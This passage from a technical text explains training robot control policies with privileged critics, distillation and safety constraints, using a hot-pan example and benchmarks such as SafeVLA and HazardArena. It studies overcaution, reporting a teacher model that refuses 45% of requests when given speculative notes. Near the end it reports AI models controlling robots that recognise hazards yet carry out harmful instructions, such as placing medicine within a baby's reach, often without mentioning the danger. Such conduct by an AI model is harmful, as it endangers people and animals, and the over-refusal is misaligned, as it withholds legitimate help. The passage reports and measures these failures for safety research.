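A distilled student would learn nothing from burning its fingers in simulation, however often it happened, because its loss only compares its actions with the teacher's. The main alternative is to train the student itself by reinforcement learning. The student acts on its own camera images, and the simulator penalises it for the harm it causes, using privileged information only to score its actions.

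### The actor and the critic

Most methods of this kind train two networks. The actor is the policy, which chooses actions. The critic estimates how many points the actor will earn from a given situation onward, or after a given action. Training makes the actor more likely to repeat actions that score above its average and less likely to repeat the rest. Engineers discard the critic before putting the actor on the robot, so the critic can receive information the robot will never have.

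Take the hot-pan payoffs from before, with one pan in ten hot, and give the critic the temperature. It learns four scores:

| | Cold pan (90% of pans) | Hot pan (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Bare fingers | 1 | −20 |
| Tool | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Bare fingers score 0.4 points more than the tool on a cold pan, and the tool scores 20.6 more on a hot one. The actor receives the same image either way, so its updates combine the two differences, weighted by how often each kind of pan appears: 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 in favour of bare fingers and 0.1 × 20.6 = 2.06 in favour of the tool. The actor therefore learns to use the tool on every pan, whereas nine in ten of a teacher's labels for the same pans would be for bare fingers. The severity of a burn also matters again, since a penalty of 2,000 points would raise the figure in favour of the tool from about 2 to 200.

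Engineers who would rather set a limit on burns than choose a penalty can use the multiplier λ from the constrained decision process. Suppose a bare grasp earns 1 point on any pan and each burn subtracts λ points. A teacher that reads the temperature stops grasping hot pans once λ passes 0.4. A student without the temperature switches to the tool only when λ passes 4, because just a tenth of its grasps cause burns. If engineers set λ while training the teacher, it stops rising well below 4. If they train the student directly, its own burns keep raising λ until the student switches to the tool.

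### Scoring camera-based actions with the exact state

Pinto and colleagues brought this "asymmetric" actor-critic to robot learning in 2017. Their actor received images of 100 by 100 pixels, and their critic received the exact positions and velocities of the robot and the block it had to move. After each step, training moved the critic's score for the action toward

reward + γ × (critic's score for the actor's next action in the next state)

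where γ is the discount factor. The critic works from a short list of numbers instead of tens of thousands of pixels, so it learns faster and gives the actor useful guidance sooner. Pinto and colleagues also varied the simulated textures, lighting and camera position. A real robot arm could then pick up, push and move blocks without any training on real images.

Baisero and Amato (2022) point out in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* that each image in these tasks gave a nearly complete view of the workspace, so the image and the state held much the same information in different forms.

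### Why the critic needs the student's history

A critic that receives only the state is good enough for a single choice between fingers and tool, but it can mislead the actor when the robot can check first. Suppose the robot again has the temperature probe and loses 0.1 points for each test. The actor has learned what to do with a reading, but it usually skips the test and uses the tool.

The pan is just as hot after the test as before, so a critic that receives only the pan's temperature and position gives the same score both times. The test then appears to lose 0.1 points and gain nothing. A critic that also receives the actor's history can tell the two situations apart:

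| | Score before the test | Score after it | Gain, less 0.1 for the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold pan | 0.6 | 1 | +0.3 |
| Hot pan | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.1 |

The average gain is 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.26 points, the same net value for the test as before, so the actor learns to test.

Baisero and Amato prove the general result. Let V(h) be the average number of points that follow history h. A critic V(s) that receives only the state gives unbiased guidance if its average over the states possible after h equals V(h). Now take two histories that leave the robot with the same belief but lead the actor to behave differently. Their true values usually differ, but the average of V(s) over the same belief has to be the same for both, so it must be wrong for at least one of them. If the critic receives both the history and the state, the equation

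V(h) = Σₛ P(s | h) × V(h, s)

always holds, and the critic's guidance is right on average.

They compared the critics on eight navigation tasks. In Heaven-Hell, an agent reaches a fork with heaven on one side and hell on the other, and it can find out which is which only by visiting a priest first. In both versions of the task, the agent learned to do this only when its critic received both the history and the state. The state-only critic gave the fork the same value whether or not the agent had visited the priest, and it was competitive in only one of the eight tasks.

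Engineers could fix a state-only critic for the pan by adding the probe's reading to the state, but they would have to know in advance which checks matter. A critic with the full history doesn't require them to know this.

### How much the critic needs to know

Unbiased guidance is not necessarily faster to learn from. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan, 2025) explains why it can be, using an example with two labelled doors. One leads to a treasure room that gives 1 point per step, and the other leads to a tiger's room that gives none. Both rooms are dark, the robot can never leave, and it remembers only its latest observation.

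With γ = 0.9, standing at the treasure door is worth 9 points to a robot that always enters, and standing at the tiger's door is worth 0. A critic without the state gives "dark" a value of 5, the average of the two rooms. It learns each door's value from the value of what comes next, so it gives both doors 4.5, even though their labels are visible. A critic that also receives the state can tell the rooms apart and learns the correct values.

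Lambrechts and colleagues prove an upper bound on the critic's error that includes a term for this kind of confusion. The term grows with the difference between the belief based on the full history and the belief based on the robot's limited memory. Giving the critic the state removes this term but can enlarge another, which comes from fitting the actor's update. The proof covers linear critics and a fixed form of memory, so it is only a guide to what happens in deep networks that learn what to remember.

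The critic does not need the whole state either. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (Ebi, Ernst and colleagues, 2026) proves that any extra signal that depends on the state leaves the guidance unbiased, as long as the critic also has the history. Engineers could add only the pan's temperature to that history. The choice of signal affects how noisy the learning is, but not which policy is best.

In one of their tests, two of the five numbers in the state determined almost all of the reward. The total score over training was 123,000 when the critic received those two numbers and the two that the agent could observe, 119,000 when it received the full state, and 106,000 when it received no extra signal. Scores varied by about 17,000 between runs, so this is only weak evidence that giving the critic less information can be better.

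Ebi and colleagues also propose choosing signals before training by checking whether they help predict the score in a sample of random behaviour. Their sample had 250 runs. If each run involved one pan and one pan in a thousand were hot, such a sample would contain no hot pan 78% of the time, and the temperature would then look useless.

### Imitating only where the teacher can be copied

Learning everything from reward throws away the teacher's skill at things a student can copy, such as how to hold a pan level. ADVISOR, the method with which Weihs and colleagues solved Poisoned Doors, combines the two:

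loss = w × imitation loss + (1 − w) × reward loss

Training calculates the weight w, which lies between 0 and 1, separately for each state. An auxiliary network receives the student's observations and learns only to imitate the teacher. The weight is close to 1 where the auxiliary network predicts the teacher's action well and close to 0 where it cannot, so in those latter states the student learns mostly from reward.

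Suppose w = e^(−αD), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher and the auxiliary network, and α = 4. With four doors in Poisoned Doors, the auxiliary network gives each unlocked door a probability of one third. D is then log 3 and w is about 0.01, so the teacher has almost no influence on the student.

The pan is harder for this method because the teacher is predictable most of the time. On hot pans, the auxiliary network assigns the teacher's choice a probability of only 0.1, and w is 0.0001. On cold pans, the probability is 0.9 and w is 0.66, so imitation still pushes the student toward using bare fingers. If the reward loss is the average points with the sign reversed, the best student under the combined loss grasps 30% of pans with bare fingers. It touches a hot pan in 3% of trials, which is better than 9% but far from zero. As hot pans become rarer, w on cold pans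 gets closer to 1.

A larger α would help. Weihs and colleagues also suggest a better solution, using the largest disagreement among all states that look the same to the student. Since hot and cold pans look the same, w would then be close to 0 for both.

### PIGDreamer and its distilled rival

Huang and colleagues tested a privileged critic on tasks with an explicit safety cost. Their system, PIGDreamer, trains two world models, one on 64 × 64 colour images and one on privileged information such as the positions of hazards. The actor uses only the image-based model. The critics and the networks that predict reward and cost receive privileged information. Training also uses it in a loss that pulls the image-based model's internal summary toward a better-informed one. A Lagrangian method controls the safety cost.

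They compared it with SafeDreamer, a similar system without privileged information, and with a version that trains a privileged teacher and distils it into a student. These are averages over three tasks in Guard, a benchmark in which simulated walking robots have to reach goals among hazards:

| | Reward | Safety cost | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDreamer | 4.52 | 4.24 | 15.0 |
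| Distilled student | 1.08 | 11.87 | 21.5 |
| PIGDreamer | 10.68 | 4.59 | 19.1 |

The distilled student earned about a quarter of SafeDreamer's reward at nearly three times the safety cost, so in this case copying a privileged teacher was much worse than having no privileged information. PIGDreamer more than doubled SafeDreamer's reward but was no safer. In the humanoid task, the safety cost was 10.6 for PIGDreamer, 10.8 for SafeDreamer and 24.1 for the distilled student.

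PIGDreamer's safety advantage over distillation was clearer in Safety-Gymnasium, a benchmark where simpler simulated robots drive to goals, push objects and press buttons. Over five tasks, the distilled student averaged a reward of 9.5 and a cost of 6.9, while PIGDreamer averaged a reward of 12.6 and a cost of 1.3. The size of the safety gap is uncertain because another comparison in the same appendix lists PIGDreamer's cost as 12.5 in the button task and 6.8 in a racing-car task, compared with 2.0 and 1.2 in this one.

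Most of PIGDreamer's improvement came from the loss that aligns the internal summaries, not from its critic. When Huang and colleagues removed that loss, the system did only slightly better than one with no privileged information. The alignment trains the image-based model to infer hidden facts from what the camera has recorded, so it should help with a hazard that has just left the frame, but not with a hot steel pan, because the camera doesn't record heat.

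### What PIGDreamer's theorem proves

Huang and colleagues also offer a theorem in support of privileged information. It compares two values for the same belief b:

Σₛ b(s) × V*(s) ≥ V*(b)

On the left, V*(s) is the most a robot with full knowledge can earn from state s. On the right, V*(b) is the most a robot that has only the belief b can earn. For the pan, the left side is 0.96, and the right side is 0.6 without a probe and 0.86 with one.

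The inequality is correct, because choosing the best action separately for each state can't be worse than choosing one action for all of them. But only a robot that reads the temperature while it works can earn 0.96. PIGDreamer's actor has just a camera, and no method of training can raise its best possible score above the right-hand side. The theorem therefore does not show that privileged training produces a better policy, or a safer one. (The left side is the same optimistic value that QMDP assumes the robot will have from the next step on.)

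Fortunately, the algorithm does not follow the theorem. Its critics receive both a summary of the actor's history and the privileged information, and they estimate the return of this actor rather than that of an all-knowing one. This is much closer to the kind of critic that Baisero and Amato justify. The support for PIGDreamer comes from its experiments.

### Teaching real robots to look first

Privileged information can also come from extra sensors or software in a laboratory. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors*, trained real robot arms this way. Their method is a form of cloning in which some recorded actions count more than others:

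weight of an action = exp(advantage / β)

The advantage is how much better the action is than the average action in that situation, as estimated by a critic that receives the extra information. A small β concentrates training on the best actions.

In a simulated task, an arm with a camera on its wrist had to find an object and pick it up. A distilled student copied its teacher's habit of going straight for the object, but it often couldn't see the object, so it went to the middle of the workspace. Its success rate levelled off at 80% because it missed objects in the corners. With the new method, the arm learned to scan the workspace first and reached 100%.

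A real arm then had to pick up an object using only its joint readings and the object's starting position. It succeeded in 89% of trials, compared with 55% when the critic had no extra information and 41% with plain cloning.

In four more tasks, a larger arm searched shelves and cabinets for a toy with its wrist camera. Once it had found the toy, it handed over to π₀, an existing VLA, for the grasp. These are averages over the four tasks:

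| | Toy grasped | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues' method | 45% | 38 |
| Same method, no extra information for the critic | 17% | 42 |
| Cloning | 17% | 77 |
| Scripted search of every hiding place | 35% | 173 |
| π₀ alone | 20% | 256 |

The robot learned these searches from about 30 to 150 human demonstrations per task, with no practice of its own, and the critic picked out the parts worth copying. This approach is useful where people already know how to check for a hazard and can demonstrate it.

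None of the tasks involved a hazard, and the exponential weighting could make a policy less safe if one did. A weight can't fall below zero, so a disastrous action counts about as little as a mildly bad one. Suppose a policy already uses the tool on 99% of pans, and β is 0.1. When it occasionally grasps a cold pan with bare fingers, it scores 0.4 points above average, so those grasps get a weight of about 52. The bare-fingered grasps that caused burns get a weight of almost zero, so they don't offset the grasps of cold pans. After one update, the policy grasps 22% of pans with bare fingers. Averaging the advantage over all the look-alike pans before taking the exponential would avoid this, as would a much larger β.

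### Learning to search from a teacher that never does

Poddar, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration*, show that distillation can produce searching after all, if the student learns from a record of its own failures. Their method, ASTEROID, repeats three steps:

1. The student attempts the task, and the engineers keep a record of what it observed, what it did and what reward it received.
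2. The teacher, which knows the hidden fact, performs the task from there.
3. The student learns to predict the teacher's whole sequence of actions, with its own earlier record as part of the input.

Suppose the goal is behind one of three doors, A, B or C. In runs where the student has tried A and failed, the teacher goes to B half the time and to C half the time. In runs where A and B have both failed, it always goes to C. The student still averages the teacher's actions, but each failed attempt in its history rules out another door. The result is close to posterior sampling, in which an agent picks one possibility at random according to its belief and acts as if it were true until the evidence rules it out. Training on whole sequences, instead of DAgger's separate labels for each step, keeps the student from wavering between doors.

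In simulated robot tasks, ASTEROID needed up to about 100 times fewer interactions than reinforcement learning. Poddar and colleagues also had a real arm, with its cameras off, find and lift a cube by trying to grasp in different places. Success rose by 40% over standard distillation in ten trials.

They also point out that the student cannot learn checks the teacher doesn't perform, and that it may explore unsafely. Both problems arise with the pan. The student would never use the probe, and its record would not show that a pan is hot until after a burn. ASTEROID would prevent the second burn, but the first would still happen in 9% of trials, as with an ordinary distilled student.

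### Rare harms and the simulator's odds

A student that learns from reward has to encounter each harm in simulation, which can take a very long time. Suppose one pan in a thousand is hot and a burn subtracts 2,000 points. A bare grasp then averages about −1 point, compared with 0.6 for the tool. But there is a 61% chance that 500 bare grasps will include no hot pan, in which case the student would rate bare fingers above the tool. Estimating the average to within half a point takes about 16,000 grasps.

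Engineers can speed this up by making half of the simulated pans hot and correcting the scores to compensate. They multiply the points from each hot pan by 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002 and those from each cold pan by 0.999 / 0.5 = 1.998. The average stays at −1, but estimating it to the same precision now takes about 36 grasps. This is an advantage over distillation, where showing the hazard more often changes what the student learns. The correction works for a fact like temperature that the simulator sets at the start of a run. It is harder to apply to harms that depend on a long chain of events, such as a person walking round a corner at the wrong moment.

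The correction also requires engineers to know how common hot pans are, and the student's behaviour depends heavily on that figure. With the original penalty of 20 points, a student trained where one pan in a hundred is hot correctly learns to use bare fingers, which average 0.79 points. In a kitchen where one pan in ten is hot, that student averages −1.1 points, 1.7 worse than using the tool. Overestimating the frequency loses far fewer points. A student trained with one hot pan in ten always uses the tool, which loses only 0.19 points per pan in a kitchen where one in a hundred is hot. Engineers who are unsure how often a severe hazard occurs should therefore set its frequency in the simulator on the high side.

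## Language-driven robots and hazards they cannot see

Most vision-language-action models (VLAs) build on a network trained on many images and texts, so a VLA may link a lit stove with heat before it has ever controlled a robot. Its safety training still depends on which events a simulator counts as harm. In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a VLA directly on simulated harm, with no teacher at that stage.

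### Five costs from the simulator's state

The robot moves through houses in AI2-THOR, looking for objects and picking them up. Its policy receives two colour camera images, an instruction such as "find a bed" and a record of up to 100 earlier steps. Meanwhile the simulator checks for five kinds of violation, each with a cost of 1:

- Corner: the robot collides in a spot where the simulator's map shows few reachable points nearby.
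- Blind spot: the robot hits an object that is out of view now but was in view earlier.
- Fragile collection: the robot touches and disturbs an object in a dense cluster.
- Critical point: the robot disturbs an object that was close to falling. To find such objects, the simulator pushes each one lightly, records which ones move and puts them all back.
- Dangerous equipment: the robot touches and disturbs an object on a list of dangerous types, such as handsaws.

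A camera can show most of what these checks depend on, such as walls, narrow gaps and crowded shelves. A blind-spot cost applies only if the robot saw the object earlier, so a robot that backs into something it has never seen incurs none. Critical points are harder to identify by sight. A knife hanging over a table edge looks unstable, but the push test may also pick out objects that look steady.

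None of the five costs depends on temperature or contents. Zhang and colleagues give active stovetops as an example of dangerous equipment, but their check uses only the object's type, so touching a cold stove incurs the same cost as touching a hot one. The rule is therefore a precaution. A policy can learn it from images, but it would also teach a cooking robot to avoid the stove.

The training loop has four steps:

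1. The engineers start from SPOC, a model that learned by imitating expert runs in simulation.
2. The policy attempts tasks in simulated houses, and the simulator records its reward and its violations.
3. Reinforcement learning updates the policy to raise (reward − λ × cost) / (1 + λ), where λ is the multiplier from constrained training. The division keeps the updates from growing as λ rises.
4. The measured cost moves λ up or down as usual, and steps 2 to 4 repeat.

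The baseline was FLaRe, which fine-tunes the same starting model on task success alone. Zhang and colleagues set the cost limit at 20% of FLaRe's final cost. The average violations per run, summed over three tasks (finding an object, picking one up, and doing both), were 62.8 for FLaRe and 10.3 for SafeVLA, which is the 83.58% reduction the paper reports. Two thirds of the drop comes from the combined task. SafeVLA also succeeded slightly more often in all three tasks. Subtracting the costs from FLaRe's reward at a fixed weight reduced the total only to 30.4.

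A breakdown by type shows where the improvement came from:

| Violations per run | Starting model | FLaRe | SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 7.451 | 7.790 | 0.535 |
| Blind spot | 5.050 | 3.730 | 1.090 |
| Fragile collection | 0.208 | 0.250 | 0.025 |
| Critical point | 0.350 | 0.220 | 0.055 |
| Dangerous equipment | 0.218 | 0.020 | 0.065 |

Corners and blind spots made up 96% of FLaRe's cost. SafeVLA made contact with dangerous equipment three times as often as FLaRe, although Zhang and colleagues describe an improvement in every category. The totals suggest that these figures come from the navigation task's 200 test houses. If so, SafeVLA made 13 contacts and FLaRe made 4, a difference that could be due to chance.

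However, the training gives the policy little specific incentive to avoid dangerous equipment. It adds the five costs together under a single λ, and the limit in the navigation task is about 2.3 violations per run, so a policy could touch a dangerous object twice in every run and stay within the limit. Zhang and colleagues leave weighting the costs by severity to future work.

When Zhang and colleagues trained the policy in simple one-room scenes without the risky arrangements, its cost in the navigation task was 5.01 instead of 1.85.

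### A teacher that has the target's position

Zou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Stem*, do use a teacher. They left an existing VLA unchanged and trained a small policy, called Stem, to steer the arm around obstacles. The VLA plans the next eight steps from its camera images, and Stem converts this planned path into the motions that the arm carries out. Stem itself receives no images:

| Input | Teacher | Student |
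|---|---|---|
| The VLA's planned path | Yes | Yes |
| Joint positions and gripper pose | Yes | Yes |
| Position and size of up to three obstacles | Yes | Yes |
| Position of the target object | Yes | No |

Teacher and student therefore receive the same information about hazards. The student's input lacks only the target's position, which the student can partly infer from the planned path because the path normally leads toward the target.

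The student trains on reward and imitation together:

loss = reinforcement learning loss + 0.1 × KL(student's action probabilities, teacher's action probabilities)

The reward depends on success, closeness to the planned path and collisions. The order inside the divergence is the reverse of the one in ordinary distillation, which changes the best copy of the teacher. If one in ten of the familiar pans is hot and the teacher makes the right choice for 99% of pans, a student that learned the ordinary average of the teacher's choices would use bare fingers on 89% of them. With the reversed order, the best copy is a geometric average, which favours the teacher's most common action, so imitation alone would make the student even less careful, using bare fingers on 97.5% of pans.

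The small weight on imitation prevents that. If the reward loss is the negative of the average points, the student that minimizes the combined loss uses the tool on almost every pan. With an imitation weight of 1 instead of 0.1, it would use bare fingers on 88% of them.

Zou and colleagues report no scores for the teacher of the full system, so the size of its imitation gap is unknown. They do compare the student with a policy trained on the same reward without a teacher. In this task the robot puts household objects into a container:

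| | Without a teacher | With a teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Success, no obstacles | 29% | 71% |
| Success without collision, fixed obstacles | 5% | 58% |
| Success without collision, moving obstacles | 9% | 60% |
| Collisions, fixed obstacles | 31% | 18% |
| Collisions, moving obstacles | 44% | 12% |

The student learned to get back on course after avoiding an obstacle, which the policy trained without a teacher rarely did. Over three tasks with fixed and moving obstacles, Stem averaged a collision-free success rate of 52.8%, compared with 23.7% for the better of two barrier-function filters. The filters often prevented a collision but then spoiled the grasp.

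On a real arm, Stem reduced collisions from 73–100% of trials to 20–40%, with 15 trials for each combination of task and obstacle type. An extra camera located the obstacles by reading printed markers on them. A hot pan without a marker would not appear in Stem's input, and a marked pan would appear as a box to go around, whatever its temperature.

### Scores in place of hazard labels

A simulator may record that something went wrong during a run without recording which moments were dangerous. Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, fill this gap with a vision-language model, which takes an image and a text and answers in text:

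1. The robot performs many runs, and each gets one label from the simulator, safe or unsafe.
2. The vision-language model scores single camera frames from 0 to 1 on several questions, such as how close the nearest obstacle is. For household scenes, one question covers contact with sharp, hot or electrical objects.
3. A weighted sum of the scores gives a severity ρ for each frame. Logistic regression on the run labels fits two numbers, a and b, so that the estimated probability of "unsafe" is 1 / (1 + e^(−(aρ + b))). The frame's safety margin is −(aρ + b).
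4. A critic learns to predict the smallest margin still to come. Where its prediction is above a threshold, the policy trains on task reward alone. Elsewhere, it trains only to raise the predicted margin.

The scorer can detect a glowing ring, steam or a flame. It gives two identical-looking pans the same score, so the regression cannot separate them. Even if the simulator labelled every burn, the labels could change only a and b, which apply to all frames alike. At best, the regression outputs the average risk of pans that look the same.

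That average would still be useful if the training weighed it against the severity of a burn, but the regression only gives safe and unsafe runs equal total weight. A well-fitted margin therefore turns negative when a frame's risk is above the average for all runs. This cut-off is the same for a bumped chair and a burn, so a pan with a 2% chance of being hot could count as safe simply because robots bump into chairs more often.

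Hidden contents raise the same difficulty unless a label identifies them. One of the household questions also asks about objects that have left the robot's view. The scorer receives only one frame at a time, so its answer to that question is a guess.

Tayal and Nambi checked the scorer on SafeVLA's navigation task, using pairs of frames with one from an unsafe run and one from a safe run. The scorer rated the frame from the unsafe run as riskier in 54.8% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. This figure somewhat understates the scorer's ability, because an unsafe run also contains many harmless frames.

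The trained policy nevertheless did better than SafeVLA. A run counts as a success here only if it has no violations:

| | Navigation: success | Navigation: violations | Fetching: success | Fetching: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeVLA | 59% | 1.82 | 34% | 8.98 |
| ShieldVLA, simulator's collision signal | 65% | 1.60 | 60% | 7.14 |
| ShieldVLA, scores from the vision-language model | 68% | 1.44 | 49% | 5.50 |

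The middle row uses the same critic with a plain collision signal in place of the scores. It shows more than half of the improvement in navigation, so much of the benefit comes from how the policy uses the critic. In fetching, the scores reduced violations further but also reduced success.

### What general knowledge adds to a belief

ShieldVLA relies on an argument that applies to VLAs more widely: a model with enough general knowledge may not need a heat sensor, because pans on lit stoves are usually hot. This is a reasonable argument about probabilities. Suppose that one pan in ten stands on a lit burner and 91% of those are hot, while only 1% of the others are. One pan in ten is then hot overall, as before, but a robot that recognises a lit burner no longer has to treat all pans alike. With 20 points lost for each burn, the options compare like this:

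| Robot | Trials with a hot pan touched | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| Copies an all-seeing teacher, ignores the burner | 9% | −0.93 |
| Copies the same teacher, recognises the burner | 1.7% | 0.60 |
| Always uses the tool | 0% | 0.60 |
| Makes the best choice, recognises the burner | 0.9% | 0.77 |
| Reads the temperature | 0% | 0.96 |

Recognising the burner helps the distilled student a great deal, because it makes the teacher's actions much easier to predict from the image. A temperature reading would let a robot that chooses well improve on always using the tool, and recognising the burner gives it nearly half of that improvement.

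A robot cannot tell from general knowledge how hot a particular pan is. With the robot that chooses best, all the remaining burns come from hot pans away from the burner, such as one that someone has just moved to the counter. The robot estimates a 1% chance that a pan away from the burner is hot, so it is wrong every time one is.

If a burn subtracts 2,000 points, a 1% risk of one is far too high for the robot to use its bare fingers. It should then use the tool on every pan, which would average 0.60, the same as if it could not recognise burners. A robot that could read the temperature would still average 0.96. So the more severe the harm, the less a better guess can replace a sensor.

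The guess is also based on kitchens in general. But in a home where the cook regularly sets hot pans aside, 5% of the pans away from the burner might be hot. A bare grasp of a pan away from the burner would then average −0.05 points at the original penalty, and the robot should have used the tool.

### Recognising a danger and acting on it

General knowledge helps only if it affects the robot's actions. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests this with pairs of safe and unsafe tasks that need nearly the same movements. In one pair, the robot puts a power bank on a tray in the safe version and on a stove in the unsafe version. The benchmark has 51 risky scenarios in seven categories, including fire, electricity, chemicals and food. For the main experiments, Chen and colleagues used ten pairs and fine-tuned four VLAs on 1,000 demonstrations of safe tasks only.

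Getting better at the safe tasks also made the models better at the unsafe ones. After training, the VLA π₀ completed 36% of safe tasks and 33% of unsafe ones. In the stove pair, the rates were 45% and 46%. Completion rates understate the danger, because a robot may drop the object at the last moment. Chen and colleagues therefore recorded whether the robot reached the point just before the harm, which π₀ did in 61% of unsafe runs. On a real arm, with harmless stand-ins such as a soft mannequin for a baby, π₀ completed 46.0% of safe tasks and 39.6% of unsafe ones.

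They then added an equal number of demonstrations in which the arm receives an unsafe instruction, approaches and retreats. In simulation, unsafe completions fell from 33% to 4% with no loss on safe tasks, and on the real arm they fell to 0.4%. The remaining failures in simulation were mostly in pairs of tasks that look and sound alike, such as handing different objects to a baby. The averaging problem would return in the extreme case of two identical pans and the instruction "pick up the pan".

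Chen and colleagues also tried a separate vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-32B, as a judge that could stop the robot. Its results depended heavily on its input:

| Judge's input | Unsafe tasks stopped | Safe tasks stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Image and instruction | 83% | 14% |
| Instruction only | 92% | 25% |
| Image only | 24% | 13% |

When given both the image and the words, the judge stopped every electrical and fire hazard but no hazard to property, such as throwing away valuables. Most of its success came from the words. The test with images alone is a little unfair, since the judge could not tell what the robot was about to do. Still, a request to pick up a pan doesn't reveal that the pan is hot, so the judge would have to learn that from the image.

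HazardArena does not include hazards that depend only on a hidden state, such as temperature, because the two versions of each task always differ in the objects involved and in the instruction.

The household benchmark by Chang and colleagues comes closer, because some of its instructions are ordinary. It has 91 hazardous scenes and 12 safe ones. In the hazardous scenes, the task cannot be completed safely, so the robot should refuse. Chang and colleagues tested eight VLAs and twelve vision-language models that controlled the robot by calling motion tools. They also showed the vision-language models the same hazardous scenes and asked whether following the instruction would be risky.

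| | Called risky when asked | Refused when in control | Caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 72.2% | 26.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0% | 56.8% | 39.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 87.5% | 7.0% | 67.4% |
| All twelve models | 87.3% | 27.3% | 37.4% |

(In the remaining runs, the models failed at the task for other reasons.)

The first column may overstate the models' ability to recognize risk, because it covers only hazardous scenes and a model that called everything risky would score 100%. But the gap between the first two columns is too large to ignore. In 48.7% of the harmful runs, the model never mentioned the hazard or the victim in its notes. Reminding the models that the people and animals in the images were living beings reduced harm from 37.4% to 30.4%, so at least some of the failures came from inattention rather than a lack of knowledge.

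The harm rate was highest, at 49.7%, when the instruction was ordinary and only the image showed the danger. It was 25.2% when the instruction alone made the danger plain. The poisoning scenes come closest to testing hidden contents. The robot is told to put a closed bottle of medicine or cleaner next to food or within reach of a baby or kitten, and the model can infer what the bottle holds from general knowledge. The models refused in only 6.7% of these runs and caused harm in 61.1%.

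The VLAs almost never refrained from acting. Fine-tuning one of them, π₀.₅, on demonstrations without hazards raised its harm rate from 19.0% to 34.6%, because the model became better at the tasks.

Even this benchmark cannot test whether a robot guesses correctly about a hazard it cannot see. Chang and colleagues had to leave out gas leaks and chemical burns, which LIBERO cannot represent, and the whole hygiene category, because they could not show dirt on a surface. They also made every remaining hazard visible from the start. One scene has a frying pan that has just come off a lit burner. The benchmark defines this pan as hot, and no matching scene has a cold pan that looks the same. A robot with perfect general knowledge could therefore get full marks and still burn itself on a hot pan left on the counter.

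Distillation can pass on uncertainty if the teacher has some. In *Can Vision-Language Models Stay Helpful When Facing Implicit Risks?*, Deng, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model that answers questions and does not control a robot. The teacher was a frozen copy of the same model that also received notes on what the user might intend. It opened 12.9% of its answers with a refusal when it had no notes, 45.0% when the notes included speculation about motives, and 12.1% when they were limited to the evidence and a list of what remained unclear. The student learned to match the word probabilities of the teacher with the evidence-based notes, but did not receive the notes itself. The share of its answers that were both safe and helpful rose from 43.9% to 53.5% on two pooled benchmarks. In one example, other models refused or made an assumption about whether the user had permission,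 while the student left the question open and gave conditional advice. The student seems to have kept some of the teacher's uncertainty, although the only evidence is examples like this and scores from a model acting as judge. The notes were also based on the same image and request that the student received, so they contained no hidden fact. A teacher that knew the user's real intention would have had no uncertainty about it to pass on.
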